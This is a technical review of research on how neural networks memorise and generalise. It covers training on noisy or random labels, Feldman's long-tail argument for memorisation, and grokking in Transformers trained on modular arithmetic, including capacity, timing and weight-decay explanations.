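When only some labels are wrong, a network can learn the pattern in the correct labels and memorise the exceptions. Zhang and colleagues' image classifiers did both. On noisy sparse parities, Transformers at first learned only the rule, while LSTMs only memorised the labels.

In interpreting such results, some researchers treat memorising and generalising as separate modes of learning that proceed differently during training and end in different solutions. Others think one network does both at once with the same weights, and that memorising can leave the general solution intact or even depend on it.

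### How training on noise differs from training on real data

In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) tested whether networks memorise real data in the same way as noise by comparing training on the two. They trained two-layer perceptrons on MNIST and small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, with the real data, with random labels, or with noise in place of the images.

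Real data has both easy and hard examples. Arpit and colleagues trained a perceptron 100 times, for one epoch each time, and counted how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. With noise images, the counts varied only as much as they would by chance if all the examples were equally hard. With random labels on real images, the variation was between these two, so the networks still made some use of patterns shared between examples.

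They also measured how much each training example affected the loss later in training. In a tiny network trained on 1,000 shrunken images of digits, only some of the real examples had a large effect, while nearly all of the random examples did.

Networks trained on noise had decision boundaries closer to the images. Arpit and colleagues call an image *critical* if changing each pixel by at most 0.3, on a scale of 0 to 255, can change the predicted class. Networks trained on noise had more critical images in the validation set, and the number rose during training before levelling off.

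These results are good evidence that networks use shared patterns to fit real data, but they don't rule out that networks also memorise the hard examples. If a network learned most images from patterns and memorised the rest, we would expect a few examples to be unusually influential.

Arpit and colleagues' networks needed more epochs to reach 100% training accuracy on larger datasets, especially when some of the images were noise. Attri and Guth later found the opposite, that each image had to be shown fewer times as the dataset grew. Their networks were convolutional and had to reach only 95% training accuracy, so the disagreement may come from the last few per cent.

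### Which labels networks fit first

When Arpit and colleagues gave 20% to 80% of the training images random labels, validation accuracy peaked before the networks had fitted the training set. It then fell as the networks fitted the random labels, and the number of critical images rose sharply. The researchers conclude that networks learn simple patterns first and memorise afterwards.

*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026) confirms that perceptrons learn to predict the correct labels of corrupted examples before they memorise the wrong ones. After five epochs, the networks predicted the correct label for 96% of the corrupted examples when 20% of the labels were wrong, and for 83% when 80% were wrong. By then they had memorised at most 3% of the wrong labels. Memorisation began around epochs 10 to 12, and by epoch 200 the networks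 had memorised 96% to 98% of the wrong labels.

A network can learn the correct class even when most labels are wrong, because the errors are split among the other classes and the correct label can still be the most common. If 80% of the labels are wrong and the errors are spread evenly over nine other classes, the correct class has 20% of the labels and each of the others has only about 9%.

Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2021), in *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models*, found a longer gap between learning and memorising when they fine-tuned BERT. The task was named entity recognition, which means marking the words in a text that name people, places, organisations and so on. They corrupted up to 50% of the labels in CoNLL03, a standard dataset for the task, and saw three phases:

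- *Fitting*: training and validation scores both rise quickly.
- *Settling*: neither score changes much for several epochs. BERT ignores the wrong labels, so its accuracy on them is below that of random guessing.
- *Memorisation*: the training score climbs as BERT fits the wrong labels, and the validation score falls.

During the settling phase, corrupting 30% of the labels lowered the validation score by only 0.9%. After four epochs, a simple threshold on the training loss identified the corrupted labels with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 94% when 10% of the labels were corrupted and 98% when 50% were.

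The settling phase seems to require pretraining on text. RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two other pretrained language models, also had this phase. A BERT model with random starting weights did not, and neither did an image network that Tänzer and colleagues pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. It also matters how much of the model can change during fine-tuning. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that methods that adjust only a small part of a model generally resist 20% to 60% label noise better than full fine-tuning.

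The settling phase may also require random errors. *NoiseBench* (2024) compares simulated errors in entity labels with real ones from crowd workers, automatic labelling and language models. Models memorised the real errors immediately and the simulated ones only later. A likely reason is that people and programs repeat the same mistakes, which gives the network a pattern to learn. The finding seriously limits how far Tänzer and colleagues' result applies, since practical datasets contain real errors.

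Newer work on small Transformers supports the earlier finding that networks generalise before they memorise wrong labels. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a model from scratch on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of them with wrong answers. By step 4,000, the model gave the correct answer to nearly all the corrupted sums, although it had only seen wrong answers to them. It began to memorise the wrong answers after step 5,000, and by the end of training it had fitted nearly all of them while staying almost perfect on new sums. Du and colleagues note that generalisation does not always come first, and give grokking as a counterexample.

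Liu and Lu (2026) report another exception in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*. They trained two-layer networks to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. In the earliest epochs, accuracy on wrong labels rose slightly faster than accuracy on correct ones. The same happened on MNIST with a three-layer network. Liu and Lu used the whole training set for every update, and suggest that under these conditions each wrong label can affect the weights more than a correct one.

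### What random labels teach the first layer

Even when every label is random, a network can learn some of the structure in its training images. Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, trained the convolutional network VGG-16 on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images with random labels. They then replaced its output layer and trained it on 25,000 different images.

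In one setting, the network learned the new images faster than a network trained from scratch, whether their labels were real or random, but in another it learned them more slowly. The settings differed mainly in the size of the starting weights and the number of random classes (5 in the faster setting and 50 in the slower one). The only benefit was speed, since final test accuracy on real labels was lower in both settings.

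Training usually enlarges the weights, and larger weights alone can speed up later learning. Maennel and colleagues ruled out this effect by shrinking each layer's weights back to their original size before the second round of training.

They trace the benefit to the *principal components* of the data, the directions along which the inputs vary independently, ordered by how much the inputs vary along each. They prove that training on random labels gives the first layer's weights the same principal directions as the data when the inputs are normally distributed and centred on zero.

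The proof uses symmetry. Suppose each input has two independent coordinates, and the first varies more than the second. Flipping the sign of the first coordinate in every input produces an equally likely dataset. The random labels fit the flipped and original inputs equally well, and the starting weights are equally likely to be positive or negative. The trained weight on the first coordinate is therefore also equally likely to be positive or negative, whatever the weight on the second. This makes the two weights uncorrelated, so the weights vary along the same axes as the data.

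The argument does not hold for real labels, because flipping the inputs would change which label belongs to which input. Maennel and colleagues nevertheless saw the same alignment in convolutional networks trained on real labels. They suggest this is because a patch of a few pixels contains almost no information about the label of the whole image.

To test whether alignment causes the speed-up, they drew new first-layer filters at random with the same covariance as the trained filters. In a small convolutional network, these filters gave almost the whole benefit. They then built filters for three layers directly from the images, without any random-label training. After 100 steps of training on real labels, test accuracy was 40%, compared with 31% from ordinary starting weights. After 1,000 steps, the figures were 56% and 53%.

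The harm comes from later layers, which specialise in the random labels. When the task changes, many of their ReLU units output zero for most images, leaving the network with less usable capacity. Widening a layer reduced the problem.

### Useful features from random labels

In Maennel and colleagues' experiments, the benefit was mostly a better starting point. In *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022), Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues got networks to learn much more from randomly labelled images by adding data augmentation. Their augmentations included random crops, flips and colour changes, and blending two images and their labels to match.

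Each network had a convolutional encoder, which turns an image into a list of features, and a small perceptron, called a projector, that predicts the label from those features. After training, Anagnostidis and colleagues tested the features by giving each test image the most common true label among its 20 nearest training images in feature space. The table shows the accuracy of this test, in per cent, for a ResNet18 encoder.

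| Dataset | Untrained | Random labels | Random labels, augmented | True labels | True labels, augmented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40.6 | 12.4 | 76.2 | 83.6 | 91.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 16.6 | 5.0 | 42.7 | 50.5 | 68.2 |
| TinyImageNet | 4.6 | 2.4 | 33.4 | 38.3 | 46.6 |

All the trained networks fitted their original training images perfectly. Without augmentation, training on random labels produced worse features than those of an untrained network. With augmentation, the features came fairly close in quality to those learned from true labels without augmentation. The network fitted the random labels almost entirely in the projector, and the encoder hardly adapted to them.

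The network still couldn't classify new images, because it had learned to output random labels. True labels were used only in the nearest-neighbour test. Augmentation also adds information, since it trains the network to group altered copies of a picture, which is why Maennel and colleagues left it out. The experiment therefore shows that fitting random labels need not destroy useful features, but not that random labels alone can produce them.

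Anagnostidis and colleagues attribute the result to the network's limited capacity. Augmentation multiplies the number of different images. When they gave every altered copy its own random label, the network could not fit them all in nearly a million steps. If all copies of an image share a label, the network can save capacity by learning what stays the same when the image is cropped or recoloured.

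The copies have to resemble each other for this to work. When Anagnostidis and colleagues replaced the altered copies of each of 1,000 images with 50 other photographs from the same true class, accuracy was 12.4%, compared with 54.7% for ordinary augmentation. Learning was also very slow on CIFAR-10, where neither the training loss nor the features improved for about 3,000 epochs. Both then improved rapidly.

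### Correct answers inside networks that give wrong ones

A network trained on partly wrong labels can also compute the right answer internally and then output the wrong one. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) describes networks that generalise poorly after training on corrupted labels, even though their intermediate layers still contain features that support much better predictions.

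Du and colleagues tested two explanations of how their Transformers memorised wrong answers to sums. The model might recognise a corrupted sum and retrieve the memorised answer without adding, or it might always add and then override the result. They applied the model's output step to its intermediate layers to see which answer each layer would give. Partway through the model, this answer was correct for about 50% of the corrupted sums and matched the memorised one for about 10%. By the final layer, these figures were about 0% and 100%, which supports the second explanation.

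A second task shows that memorised answers can depend on the general method. The questions had the form "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", and the general method was to identify Adam's mentor first. When Du and colleagues removed the mentor's identity from the model's internal state, the model became worse at recalling memorised wrong answers, although it could have stored them without using the mentor. Its performance on new questions fell more. The models were small and only 2% to 10% of the labels were wrong. Du and colleagues expect generalisation to collapse eventually as noise increases.

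Liu and Lu found a correct rule under much heavier noise. In their networks, each hidden unit's weights, plotted against the input number, form roughly a wave mixed with less regular components. They kept only the strongest frequency in each unit. Even when 80% of the training labels were wrong, the filtered network was almost perfect on new sums. The components they removed had mainly fitted the wrong labels.

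Designing the filter requires knowing that waves solve this kind of arithmetic, so the result is less useful for tasks whose solution nobody knows. Liu and Lu also tried dividing the network into units for generalising and units for memorising, which requires no such knowledge. This worked less well, because many units do both.

Larger networks generalised better from noisy labels once they had enough capacity to fit every label. This agrees with Arpit and colleagues' finding that noisy versions of MNIST require larger networks than the clean version for the best validation accuracy. They suggested that extra capacity lets a network store the noise without disrupting the pattern it learns, but they found no such effect for random labels on CIFAR-10.

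Memorised answers can still cause errors on similar inputs. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* describes tests in which researchers made a familiar brainteaser much simpler, and language models often gave the memorised answer anyway.

### When a single example is worth memorising

Tänzer and colleagues found that BERT's resistance to noise came with difficulty in learning rare classes. They removed all but a few of the sentences containing place names from CoNLL03. BERT needed about 25 such sentences to begin recognising places in new text, and about 100 before its score levelled off. With fewer than about 25, it still fitted the training examples, so it had memorised them without learning to recognise places in general.

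The problem was partly how BERT used its features. When Tänzer and colleagues trained it to assign each word to the class with the nearest average features, its score for places rose by 40 points with only 15 sentences.

Rare cases are also central to Feldman's (2019) argument, in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, that memorising can improve accuracy. Feldman starts by observing that many datasets have a *long tail*, meaning that rare types of example together make up a large share of the data. Photographs of birds, for instance, include many unusual species, poses and settings. A training set will contain exactly one example of many of these types.

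Feldman defines how much an algorithm memorises the label of example $i$ as

$$\Pr[\text{correct on } i \text{ after training with } i]-\Pr[\text{correct on } i \text{ after training without } i].$$

If networks label a photograph correctly in 95% of training runs that include it and 10% of runs that don't, its memorisation value is 0.85. An example memorised in this sense can help networks label new ones, although "memorisation" can also mean storing information that is useless for new examples.

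Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs in ten classes. Most come from common types, but there are also 200 uncommon types and 2,000 extremely rare ones:

| | Share of photographs, per type | Types seen exactly once | Share of new photographs from those types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 uncommon types | 0.1% | about 74 | 7.4% |
| 2,000 extremely rare types | 0.001% | about 20 | 0.02% |

Suppose also that memorising one photograph is enough to label its whole type correctly, and that the network otherwise guesses. Memorising the 74 photographs of uncommon types then lowers the error on new photographs by about 6.6 percentage points. Memorising the other 20 barely helps, but a single photograph is not enough to determine which group it belongs to, so the best strategy is to memorise all 94.

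Memorising all 94 of these labels remains the best choice even if 10% of them are wrong, because each one is still probably right. But when an example of a common type has a wrong label, similar examples show what the correct label should be, and memorising the wrong one can do harm.

Feldman proves a general version and applies it to 50,000 examples from 50,000 types, where the second most common type is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. About 17% of the examples are the only ones of their type. With ten equally common classes, the best possible error is about 15%, and an algorithm that fails to fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

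Tänzer and colleagues' success at detecting wrong labels does not contradict this, because they corrupted labels at random and most of the errors fell on words whose correct label BERT could infer from common patterns. Their result on place names, however, challenges Feldman's assumption that learning one example helps with others of its type. BERT fitted the few training examples but still failed on new ones. But it had to learn a new class, which is probably harder than learning an unusual example of a familiar one.

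### Tests of the long-tail argument

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated memorisation by training thousands of networks, each on a random 70% of the data. For each example, they compared the networks trained on it with those that weren't. Measuring memorisation directly would require retraining a network many times without each example, or millions of runs in total.

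On ImageNet, about 32% of the training images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number at random. The difference is modest, but the memorised set includes mislabelled images, which probably contribute little to accuracy.

The results on CIFAR-100 are stronger evidence. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image by at least 15 points. They found 1,015 pairs involving 888 test images, and 774 of these test images each depended on just one training image. When they removed the training images in these pairs, overall accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images it fell from 72% to 45%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss.

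Part of this effect comes from the many nearly identical photographs in CIFAR-100. Feldman and Zhang found that influences above 40 points almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together. But more than 80% of the influences they found were smaller, and most of those came from similar but separate photographs.

Feldman also cites results from differentially private training, which strictly limits how much any single example can affect the trained network. In one comparison, private training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on MNIST and from 92.8% to 82.7% on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The long-tail argument predicts such drops, although private training also adds noise that could harm learning in other ways.

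Most of the memorisation in Feldman and Zhang's networks was in the features, before the last layer. When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer on fixed features from a network that had seen all the data, 38 CIFAR-100 images had a memorisation value above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. In Anagnostidis and colleagues' experiment, memorisation seemed to be confined to the projector at the end of the network. Augmentation and the added projector may explain this cleaner separation.

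*Memory Dial* (2026) describes a method for training language models with an adjustable pressure to memorise. In all 30 combinations of model and benchmark, more pressure raised accuracy on examples seen in training, while results on unseen examples stayed stable. This is evidence that memorising need not hurt generalisation, but it doesn't show that memorising helps.

*Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025) comes closer to showing that memorisation has a benefit. In its experiments, language models first memorised facts using a special token in place of an ordinary question. They were then trained on one ordinary wording of the question for 50 of the facts in each relation, after which they could answer differently worded questions about the 50 facts left out. Models that had memorised the facts better also generalised better. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*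 (2025) extends Feldman's argument, suggesting that memorising rare features can help a model handle new combinations of them.

### Where the dispute is about definitions

Arpit and colleagues and Feldman use the word "memorisation" differently, so they seem to disagree about whether learning requires it. For Arpit and colleagues, memorisation is whatever networks do when trained on noise. They found that regularisers, especially dropout, could make networks fit random labels less well without lowering their validation accuracy on real data. Feldman and Zhang take this as a claim that learning doesn't need memorisation, and reply that the regularised networks still fitted many of the random labels and nearly all of the true ones. Such networks could still be memorising rare examples in Feldman's sense.

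"Generalising" is also ambiguous. Feldman shows that the average memorisation value over a training set equals the generalisation gap, in expectation. Zhang and colleagues' Inception network had a gap of about 14 points on the true CIFAR-10 labels and 90 points on random ones, so its average memorisation values should be about 0.14 and 0.90. Memorising is the opposite of generalising by definition if generalising means having a small gap, but the two are compatible if it means making few errors on new data. For example, a network with no training errors and 14% error on new data memorises more than one with 20% error on both, but it also predicts better.

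In language-model research, memorisation usually means producing text that resembles particular training examples, according to *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025). *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates a version of Feldman's definition for text, counterfactual memorisation, which compares models trained with and without a given passage. A famous quotation that appears in thousands of documents would count as memorised under the first definition, because the model can recite it, but would score close to zero under the second, because removing one document would make little difference. Morris and colleagues' measure, which counts the bits a model saves beyond a reference model, could give a third result, depending on whether the reference model also predicts the quotation well.

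Arpit et al. and Liu and Lu both measured accuracy on correct and wrong labels, so their results on the order of learning conflict. Training the same network once with small batches and once with the whole dataset at each step would show whether batch size explains the difference.

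## Modular arithmetic: how fast a Transformer memorises and how fast it generalises

Most of the networks trained on partly wrong labels learned the general pattern first and memorised the exceptions later. In *grokking*, a network trained on correct labels does the reverse, fitting its whole training set long before it can label new examples.

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, discovered this in small Transformers trained on arithmetic tables. Their best-known run used division modulo 97. Modular arithmetic keeps only remainders. For example, 3 divided by 5 is 2 modulo 7, because $5\times2=10$, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. Each number is a separate symbol, so the inputs don't show which numbers are larger.

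Power and colleagues trained on half of the table and tested on the rest. Training accuracy was almost perfect within 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely rose for the first 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to reach the same level.

The delay depends heavily on the amount of training data. On a related task, combining permutations of five objects, Power and colleagues found that removing 1% of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40–50% when the training set was 25–30% of the table. With much larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. On a few operations, the networks never generalised in the time allowed. For $x^3+xy^2+y$ modulo 97, they only memorised, even with 95% of the table, as they would with random labels.

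### Timing memorisation with random data

*Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* (2023) explains grokking by the speeds at which networks learn different patterns, with the ones that generalise best coming late. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye measured two such speeds directly. They trained two-layer Transformers of many sizes on division modulo ten primes between 97 and 139, using half of each table for training and ten runs per size. They recorded two times:

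- *Generalisation time*: the number of epochs until the network gets 99% of the held-out equations right.
- *Memorisation time*: the number of epochs until a network of the same size reaches 99% training accuracy on random data with the same number of bits.

The random data matches the real data only in its number of bits, though. Song and Ye drew both the inputs and the labels at random, so each example is a string of four arbitrary symbols, whereas a real equation always has the same two symbols for the division and equals signs. Zhang and colleagues' image classifiers began to fit random pixels sooner than random labels on real photographs. Random labels on the real equations could likewise take longer to memorise than Song and Ye's random data.

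### Room to memorise is not enough

For a fixed prime, the outcome depends on the network's size. The smallest networks underfit, with low accuracy on both training and test equations. Somewhat larger ones generalise immediately, with test accuracy rising no later than training accuracy, and even larger ones grok.

Song and Ye found that many networks with more than enough capacity to memorise the whole training set generalise immediately instead of memorising it first.

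For $p=113$, there are $113\times112=12{,}656$ equations, because dividing by zero isn't allowed, and half of them make a training set of 6,328. Including the two extra symbols, there are 115 possible labels, so each label takes 6.85 bits and the training set contains about 43,300 bits. These networks store 0.785 bits per parameter, so they need about 55,000 parameters to store the whole set.

How quickly a network fills that room is another matter. If $f$ is the number of bits in the data divided by the network's capacity, the memorisation times roughly follow

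$$T_{\text{mem}}\approx12.07\,e^{11.11f}.$$

With 200,000 weights, $f$ is 0.28 and memorising takes about 260 epochs. With a million weights, $f$ is 0.055 and it takes about 22. A few separate runs at $p=113$, two for each size, allow a check of the formula:

| Weights | Capacity divided by data | Epochs from the formula | Epochs measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98,748 | 1.8 | outside the fitted range | more than 30,000 |
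| 113,512 | 2.1 | 2,700 | 10,416 and 11,724 |
| 146,112 | 2.6 | 800 | 814 on average |
| 1,543,752 | 28 | 18 | 17 on average |

The formula works well for the two larger networks but is far too optimistic for the one with 113,512 weights. One likely reason is that Song and Ye stopped the main runs at 5,000 epochs and left the unfinished ones out of the averages.

Generalisation time also falls as networks grow, but much less steeply, in roughly inverse proportion to the number of weights. At $p=113$, Song and Ye's fitted law predicts that the network with 113,512 weights generalises in about 230 epochs. The same network needed over 10,000 epochs to memorise random data, so a network of that size can learn the rule long before it could have memorised the table.

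Song and Ye suggest that memorising slows down so sharply because the examples interfere with each other. Suppose each of $n$ stored examples blocks $c$ of the $P$ directions in which the weights can move. Removing the blocked part of an update for one example leaves, on average, a share $1-c/P$ of its squared length. Doing this for all the examples leaves

$$\left(1-\frac cP\right)^n\approx e^{-nc/P}.$$

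If progress slows by the same factor, memorisation time grows exponentially with the amount of data per weight, as $e^{nc/P}$. The argument assumes that the blocked directions are random and independent, but Song and Ye haven't measured whether they are.

### Where the two times cross

On this account, grokking should begin at the network size where memorising becomes faster than generalising. Across the ten primes, this crossing point had a rank correlation of 0.988 with the size at which grokking began, and it predicted that size better than capacity alone did. But grokking typically began in networks about 32% smaller than the crossing point. In smaller tests on modular addition and multiplication, the gap was about 60%.

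The case of $p=113$ suggests a reason for the gap. Song and Ye count a network size as grokking if, in every run, test accuracy reaches 98% at least one epoch after training accuracy reaches 99%. Networks with about 138,000 weights met this condition, but the shortest delay was two epochs. According to the fitted laws, a network of this size needs about 190 epochs to generalise and about 1,000 to memorise random data. Such a network is very unlikely to have memorised the table first, so the two-epoch delay probably means only that training accuracy was slightly ahead of test accuracy while the network was learning the rule.

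Scoring training accuracy with dropout on also makes memorisation look slower, which may widen the range of sizes that seem to generalise immediately.

Generalisation time doesn't measure generalisation alone either, because the network may be memorising part of the table at the same time. Division modulo a prime becomes subtraction of exponents when each non-zero number is written as a power of a suitable base, and the trained networks represent numbers partly as waves over these exponents. In one run at $p=113$, the waves that dominated the final network already had twice the share an even split would give them by epoch 40. Training accuracy reached 99% at epoch 55 and test accuracy at epoch 95, so the general solution was growing before the network had finished fitting the training set.

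Much of the networks' accuracy depends on these waves. In ten trained networks, Song and Ye removed the four to nine strongest waves from the output weights, and median accuracy fell from 99.5% to 53.4%. Removing the same number of other waves made almost no difference. This result doesn't explain what sets the speeds of memorisation and generalisation, and the link between the crossing point and the start of grokking is still only a correlation across ten primes. The two also aren't independent, because both depend partly on the measured generalisation times.

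### No consistent grokking at large primes

A larger prime means a larger table, which takes longer to memorise. A bigger network can offset this by memorising faster, but it also generalises faster. Song and Ye extrapolated both laws and found that the memorisation and generalisation times never cross beyond a prime of about 168 (95% interval 149 to 193), so no network should grok consistently past that point, whatever its size.

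They then trained networks on larger primes. At 193, 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried, from about 100,000 to 10 million weights, showed a delay in all ten runs. There were five exceptions to the predicted limit, three at 173 and one each at 181 and 191.

"No consistent grokking" can describe a model size that had a delay in most of its runs. At 197, one size had a delay in eight of its ten runs, though only of an epoch or two. Grokking counts as consistent only if every run has a delay, so the condition becomes harder to meet as runs are added.

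The figure of 168 is not very reliable, because it depends on how one fits the memorisation times. It uses a second formula, $2.94\,e^{15.5f}$, which Song and Ye fitted only to networks whose capacity was less than about 4.5 times the data. For the network with 1.5 million weights at $p=113$, this formula gives 5 epochs, but the measured time was 17. Using the first formula with the same generalisation law lowers the limit to about 117, yet Song and Ye saw consistent grokking at every prime up to 139.

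The trend is better supported because it held in a different kind of test. A smaller share of the table is quicker to memorise, so training on less of it should bring grokking back. At 197, grokking did return in networks with about 210,000 weights, which showed a delay in all five runs when trained on 30% of the table instead of 50%.

### Capacity and the word "grokking"

Morris and colleagues write in the abstract of their paper on capacity that language models memorise until their capacity fills, and that "grokking" then begins. Song and Ye seem to have found the opposite, since their networks grok only with spare capacity.

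Much of this comes from different uses of the word "grokking". Morris and colleagues' sentence is based on their double descent experiment, which compared separate models trained on larger and larger sets of text. They use "grokking" to mean that models start to generalise once the dataset is too big to memorise, not that a single network generalises late in its training. In Song and Ye's terms, a network that learns the rule because it can't store the table wouldn't be grokking.

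Morris and colleagues suggest that networks generalise because they lack the capacity to memorise every example and have to find patterns instead. This can't explain the arithmetic networks that had enough capacity for every example and still learned the rule first. Both results may hold for their own data, because the whole division table, unlike English text, follows a short rule.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, come closer to directly contradicting Song and Ye. They also used random labels to measure how much Transformers of different sizes could memorise, and trained the same kind of network on addition modulo 113. Their framework has four outcomes. If the training set exceeds the network's capacity, the network memorises part of it and then begins to generalise. If the training set fits within that capacity, the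 network first memorises all of it. It then groks, partly generalises or never generalises, depending on the amount of data.

That framework does not cover a network that has enough capacity to memorise all its training data but generalises immediately. Huang and colleagues may not have encountered this case. In their main grokking experiments, every network fitted its 2,000 to 4,000 training examples within a few epochs, so memorising was always much faster than generalising.

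Huang and colleagues also found that memorising can interfere with learning a rule. When they mixed the addition task with a task that could only be memorised, test accuracy on addition stayed near zero until the network was about 1,570 times larger than it had to be for addition alone. Liu and Lu's networks, by contrast, learned the rule internally even when 80% of the labels were wrong. The two experiments differ in architecture and in what the networks had to memorise. Huang and colleagues also judged generalisation only by the final output, so their test could have missed a rule that the network had learned internally.

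### Why a network that fits the data keeps changing

The two times help predict whether a network memorises first, but they don't explain why it would later replace a solution that already fits every training example. Varma, Shah and colleagues argue in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) that the general solution fits the examples equally well with smaller weights.

They use "circuit" loosely for any internal mechanism that turns inputs into scores. Training with weight decay minimises

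$$\text{training loss}+\frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $\lVert\theta\rVert$ is the length of the weight vector and $\alpha$ the strength of the decay. Even at 100% training accuracy, larger scores for the correct labels still lower the first term, while larger weights raise the second. A circuit is *efficient* if it produces large scores with small weights, and training gradually shifts weight towards the more efficient circuit.

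Memorising gets less efficient as the dataset grows, because the network has to store each new example. A general rule needs the same amount of squared weight however many examples there are. Suppose memorising needs 0.1 units of squared weight per example and the rule needs 200 units in total. Memorising then needs less squared weight than the rule below 2,000 examples and more above. Varma and colleagues call this turning point the *critical dataset size*. Grokking requires a dataset above that size and a rule that the network learns more slowly than it memorises the examples.

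Varma and colleagues used random labels to test the first claim. A one-layer Transformer trained on random labels can only memorise, so they attributed all of its weight to memorising. The weights needed for a given score did grow with the dataset, whereas they stayed the same in networks that had learned modular addition.

The theory also predicted two behaviours that nobody had reported. The first was that a network that has grokked should go back to memorising if it continues training on a small part of its data. It did, and test accuracy fell to near zero below a critical dataset size, which was the same for every strength of weight decay. The second was that a network trained near the critical size might end up with a mixture of both circuits. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did, including one that ended with 83% test accuracy. Successful predictions are much better evidence than an explanation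 fitted afterwards. Song and Ye's limit at 168 is also a successful prediction, though a less precise one.

Efficiency and speed are compatible explanations, because efficiency explains which solution the model ends up with and the timescales help predict which one appears first. In a simulation with two hard-coded circuits, Varma and colleagues removed the delay before generalisation by making both circuits equally fast to learn, which corresponds to Song and Ye's immediate generalisation.

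The main weakness of Varma and colleagues' account is that it relies on weight decay. Power and colleagues' million-step run grokked without it, and *When Data Falls Short* (2025) also reports grokking without weight decay on modular arithmetic, with weights that kept growing throughout training. Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete and suspect that gradient descent itself is also biased towards efficient circuits, but more weakly. That could explain why grokking is slower without weight decay, but they haven't shown it.

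### Newer experiments on weight decay and size

Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, tested many settings at once. The experiment planned 384 combinations of width, data, learning rate and weight decay, using perceptrons with two hidden layers on modular addition and division. Of the 356 runs that finished, 297 reached 95% test accuracy within 150,000 steps. The time this took was roughly proportional to

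$$H^{-0.27}D^{-2.04}\eta^{-0.50}\lambda^{-0.64},$$

where $H$ is the width, $D$ the share of the table used for training, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. Doubling the data made generalisation about four times as fast, whereas doubling the width made it only 1.2 times as fast.

Kataria concludes that data matters far more than model size. Size matters much more under Song and Ye's law, since doubling a network's width can roughly quadruple its number of weights, which would cut generalisation time to about a quarter. But they fitted that law to small networks. In one run at each of four widths from 64 to 512, generalisation time hardly depended on width, which agrees with Kataria, whose widths started at 128. Extra size probably helps a lot when the network is barely large enough and very little after that.

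The two studies agree more closely on weight decay. Quadrupling it made generalisation about twice as fast in Song and Ye's Transformers and 2.4 times as fast in Kataria's perceptrons. *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) reports that Manir and Rupa (2026) also found that regularisation and optimisation determine grokking more than architecture does.

Kataria conjectures that below a weight decay of about 1.0 the memorised solution is stable, so that generalisation is "structurally suppressed". At a decay of 0.1, fewer than 60% of the networks generalised within the limit of 150,000 steps, compared with nearly all of them at 1.0 and above. But some did generalise at 0.1, and Power and colleagues needed up to a million steps without weight decay, so the networks that didn't generalise may only have been slow.

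The weights shrank between memorising and generalising in all 14 runs where Kataria tracked them across a delay, typically to 42% of their earlier length. This fits the efficiency account. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes how this may happen. Each hidden unit has one dominant wave, which keeps growing because this reduces the training loss, while weight decay removes the unit's weaker waves. Test loss drops sharply as the weaker waves disappear.

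A network may no longer need weight decay once it has the general solution. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) describes an experiment that continued training a Transformer after it had grokked a task with nested brackets. Switching weight decay off lowered accuracy by only 0.009. The paper concludes that weight decay drives the later compression of the weights but does not make the network generalise. The claim about compression is well supported, but the experiment began after grokking, so it can't show what caused the network to generalise.
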